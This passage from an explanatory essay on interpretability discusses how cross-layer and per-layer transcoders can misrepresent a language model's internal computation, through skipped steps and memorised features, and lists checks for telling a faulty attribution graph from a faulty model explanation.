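When the answer is true, the original has three active neurons and the CLT uses only one feature. When the answer is false, the CLT uses two or three features, although the original has at most one active neuron. This may be because the researchers standardised the outputs, so an inactive neuron no longer had an output of zero. The toy model is therefore stronger evidence that a CLT can skip a step than it is for any explanation of why.

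Lange and colleagues attribute this to how little a CLT is penalized when an active feature writes to more layers. The usual sparsity penalty depends on the length of the feature's decoder vectors joined into one. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{4} = 2$. With an activation of 1 and a penalty constant of 1, the penalty for that feature is tanh(2), or about 0.96. For four separate features that each write to one layer, the total penalty would be 4 × tanh(1), or about 3.05. A TopK CLT limits only the number of active features, so the extra decoder vectors don't count toward the limit.

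A lookup table normally needs more features than a step-by-step method, but a large CLT has plenty, and inactive features add nothing to the penalty. However, the toy network has only 16 possible inputs. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that a language model may have far too many inputs for a lookup table to work, which could force a CLT to keep the intermediate steps.

### Does a skipped step matter if the answer is right?

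One reader of an online version of the work objected that unfaithfulness mattered to them only if it led to wrong predictions, and wanted to see the CLT fail on new inputs, such as values between −1 and +1. The researchers agreed that testing new inputs would be useful, but pointed out that two different methods can give the same answer on every input.

The researchers' definition is more useful for checking a model's explanation, because that requires knowing which method the model used, though the reader's narrower standard may be enough for predicting how a model will behave in a new situation.

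Another reader argued that a one-step account might be acceptable, since a single MLP layer could compute the toy function. The researchers replied that this network uses two steps, and that a CLT is supposed to show how the original network solved the task.

### Signs of shortcuts in real models

Nobody knows the full mechanism of a real language model, so the evidence from real models is less direct. Lange and colleagues trained a CLT and a set of PLTs on GPT-2 Small, with 10,000 features per layer. The first layer of the CLT often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the numbers were similar across layers in the PLTs.

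They also compared a published CLT and published PLTs for Gemma 2 2B on 60 prompts. With the CLT, almost all the direct contribution to the top answer came from features in the first two layers. With the PLTs, the contributions were spread fairly evenly across layers.

Shortcuts would produce this pattern, but a CLT should also produce it when later layers merely repeat earlier information. The pattern also varies between models. Zhuo and colleagues found more active features in the early layers of their Qwen CLT than those layers' low reconstruction errors would suggest, but the number of active features peaked in layer 16 of 36.

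Gemma 2 2B has memorised the MIT License, a standard software licence. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The PLT graph for this prediction contained one group of features for words related to selling and another for present-tense verbs. The CLT graph had no counterpart to the verb group and made the prediction look like pure memorisation.

Lange and colleagues found that the verb features were active on 11 of 20 new prompts that listed present-tense verbs, and on none of 20 control prompts. Reversing the features at a modest strength changed "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on a licence the researchers had invented. This is good evidence that the features represent something general, which the CLT's account leaves out.

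One reader thought the example showed only that this CLT had missed this feature. The researchers replied that their theory predicts such omissions and they were working on more cases. They also accept that the CLT's account of the licence could be correct and the extra structure could be an artifact of the PLTs. More cases would help, especially ones where researchers already know the answer from another method.

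Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* gives an example. GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a later year, and earlier researchers had found neurons that promote years after the starting year and suppress those before it. Goodfire's CLT also had features that promote larger numbers, but some looked more like entries in a lookup table. One affected the answer only when the war began in a year ending in 11. Another promoted endings above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it would promote 62 even if the war began in a year ending in 90.

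The CLT therefore found relevant features but divided the computation differently from the neurons. Part of the difference may arise because Goodfire selected the features using only the 1711 prompt. That selection could easily have missed features that are important for other starting years.

### The Copenhagen example

Ameisen and colleagues had already noticed that a CLT can hide steps. When their research model gave Denmark as Copenhagen's country, the CLT graph had layer 1 features in place of the PLT graph's chain of seven Copenhagen features. If each layer only strengthens the same Copenhagen signal, the CLT graph omits only repeated steps.

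In the PLT graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and then Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthen one another through the following layers. The CLT graph doesn't show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues say that if it also happens in the original model, the CLT is mechanistically unfaithful.

A single feature that writes to ten layers looks the same in the graph whether it replaces ten repetitions of one step or several distinct steps. A CLT graph is easier to read partly because it doesn't show when each step happened. That omission is acceptable for learning that "Copenhagen" led to "Denmark", but not for checking an explanation that lists intermediate steps, because the CLT may have removed those very steps.

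### A memory the original doesn't have

PLTs avoid shortcuts across layers, but they can still learn the wrong mechanism within a layer. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows this with a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$$

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned almost exactly these two features for each input. Olah then repeated one data point, with a 1 in each of the first three places and 0 everywhere else, until it made up about 5 percent of the training data.

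The transcoder learned a new feature for that point, and its ordinary features for the three inputs shifted so that they stayed inactive when the point appeared. The transcoder could then use one active feature instead of three, although the original network treats the point like any other.

Such features appeared only when the data contained repetition and training also penalised active features. Language models' training text contains many repeated passages, including software licences. A graph that seems to show a model reciting a memorised passage could therefore reflect memorisation by the transcoder rather than the model, so researchers should be careful with the CLT's account of the MIT License.

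### Training on small changes

Small changes to the input can expose a memorised point. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the extra feature has activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$ and writes that value to all three outputs:

| Input | Original network | Memorising feature |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 1, 1 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 |

The two agree on the repeated point, but in the original each output depends only on its own input.

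A Jacobian is a table of how much each output changes in response to a small change in each input. Olah proposes adding the difference between the two Jacobians to the training loss:

$$L_J = \lVert J_{\mathrm{MLP}} - J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} \rVert_F^2$$

The notation means squaring every entry of the difference and adding the squares. Calculating the full tables would take a great deal of computation for a large model, but researchers can estimate the loss by comparing how the two networks respond to changes in random directions.

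In the toy model, this removed the memorising feature, though the features for the three repeated inputs remained slightly distorted. Olah warns that a transcoder could learn to match the Jacobian using barely active features with large weights. A perfect match may also be undesirable, because if a concept is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the Jacobian will contain traces of those things even when they are irrelevant to the input.

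Published transcoders match the original's Jacobian poorly. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a similarity of about 0.3 for one layer of Gemma 3 4B, where 1 would be a perfect match. Features that closely copied individual neurons accounted for all of this similarity, and the remaining features reached only about 0.05 on their own.

Olah's point about superposition makes it hard to say how far below 1 a good transcoder should score. But if the remaining features reflected how the layer works, they should contribute more than they do. The study also found early signs of the same problem in two open cross-layer transcoders, where features that relied more on writing to later layers resembled neurons less.

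Another approach is to change the replacement model's architecture. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues replaced an MLP with units that each apply a small matrix to the residual stream, instead of writing a fixed vector as a transcoder feature does. At the same sparsity, these units matched the Jacobian of the 18-layer research model substantially better than transcoders did. Larger transcoders matched the Jacobian less well than smaller ones, so adding features may improve reconstruction while making the mechanism less faithful.

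Part of the advantage is mathematical, because a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions, while 50 matrices can respond to many more. But the results are preliminary, and some matrices are hard to interpret. In one graph, a "France" feature activated a "Paris" feature through a matrix that also seemed to stand for France.

Several other cures are possible:

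- *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) retrains a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 to stay faithful when its input changes. Most versions used fewer active features afterwards, at a slight cost in accuracy on unchanged text. The gain in robustness therefore doesn't have to make the result harder to read.
- *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) uses a "bridging loss", which feeds each model's activations through the other's remaining layers and compares the predictions. This checks whether the two models' intermediate states are interchangeable. It might not catch the toy CLT's shortcut, which produced the right state after every layer.
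- Lange and colleagues suggest penalising each decoder vector separately, so that writing to more layers costs more, or letting features write only to the next few layers. They hadn't tested either idea. A reader who tried separate penalties on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread over the layers.

Jacobian matching seems the most promising of these because it penalises a wrong response directly. But the evidence that it removes a false feature comes from a toy model, and a model's response to a small change may not show how it responds to the large interventions researchers normally use.

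### Why better scores don't settle the matter

The toy CLT's replacement and completeness scores would both be 1 despite the missing step, because it reproduced every output exactly.

A shortcut can raise the replacement score because errors compound over fewer steps. Zhuo and colleagues got higher scores, which means that features carry more of the graph's influence, but they didn't test whether the original model uses the same paths.

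A replacement with lower reconstruction error can also match the original model's predictions less closely. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* kept only the most active neurons and trained a linear correction for their output. This sparsified MLP reproduced the original MLP's outputs less accurately than transcoders did, but its predictions were closer to the original model's. Some of what a transcoder learns may therefore improve its reconstruction without affecting the model's answers.

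### Is the explanation false, or the graph?

When a model describes a step that its graph lacks, the graph may be wrong. For example, a shortcut in the CLT could hide a carry in Haiku's addition even if the graph had no error nodes and had not been pruned.

The steps that the graph does contain also need careful interpretation. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues consider the "6 plus 9" lookup features accurate in a sense, but argue that they miss structure in how models represent numbers. If a model said it added numbers by rotation, a graph of lookup features might seem to contradict it, even though both could describe the same computation.

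The following checks can help to show whether the explanation or the graph is at fault:

1. **Look at each layer.** If removing an MLP from the original changes the answer but the CLT has almost no active features in that layer, the CLT may have moved that layer's work to earlier features.
2. **Trace the answer with another kind of transcoder.** According to Neuronpedia, the circuit-tracer library supports both PLTs and CLTs. If only one graph contains the step, neither is enough to show that the explanation is false. Agreement is also limited evidence, because both kinds of transcoder train for sparsity and may have memorised the same text.
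3. **Use a method without a transcoder.** Arora and colleagues reproduced earlier CLT findings with the model's own neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, other researchers traced addition to 28 neurons in one layer. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* found matching transcoder features, and removing their contributions reduced accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 percent. Those features are more credible because a second method led to the same place.
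4. **Block the suspected step.** In the original model, stop the later layer from reading what the earlier layer wrote, while leaving the rest of the residual stream alone. If the answer changes, the later layer probably needed that information, and a graph that skips the connection is suspect. If the answer survives, the layers may only have been repeating the same signal, or another path may have compensated.
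5. **Choose inputs on which the accounts disagree.** Swapping "6 plus 9" for "2 plus 3" in Haiku would be one such test. Unusual inputs are especially useful because the transcoder is less likely to have memorised them.
6. **Retrain the transcoder from a different random start.** In one test, two transcoders with about a million features each had only about 22,000 closely matching features. A claim that depends on a feature found in just one training run is weak. This check is practical for one layer but expensive for a large CLT.

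These results matter more in combination than alone:

| What the checks show about the disputed step | More likely problem |
|---|---|
| Another method finds it, and changing it affects the answer as the explanation predicts | The graph |
| Several methods fail to find it, and the model fails the tests that should reveal it | The explanation |
| The methods disagree, and interventions have no clear effect | Unresolved |

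Outside researchers can't run most of these checks on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic hasn't released its weights. They can run them on an open model that adds by one method and describes another, but the result wouldn't show whether Haiku carries the 1.
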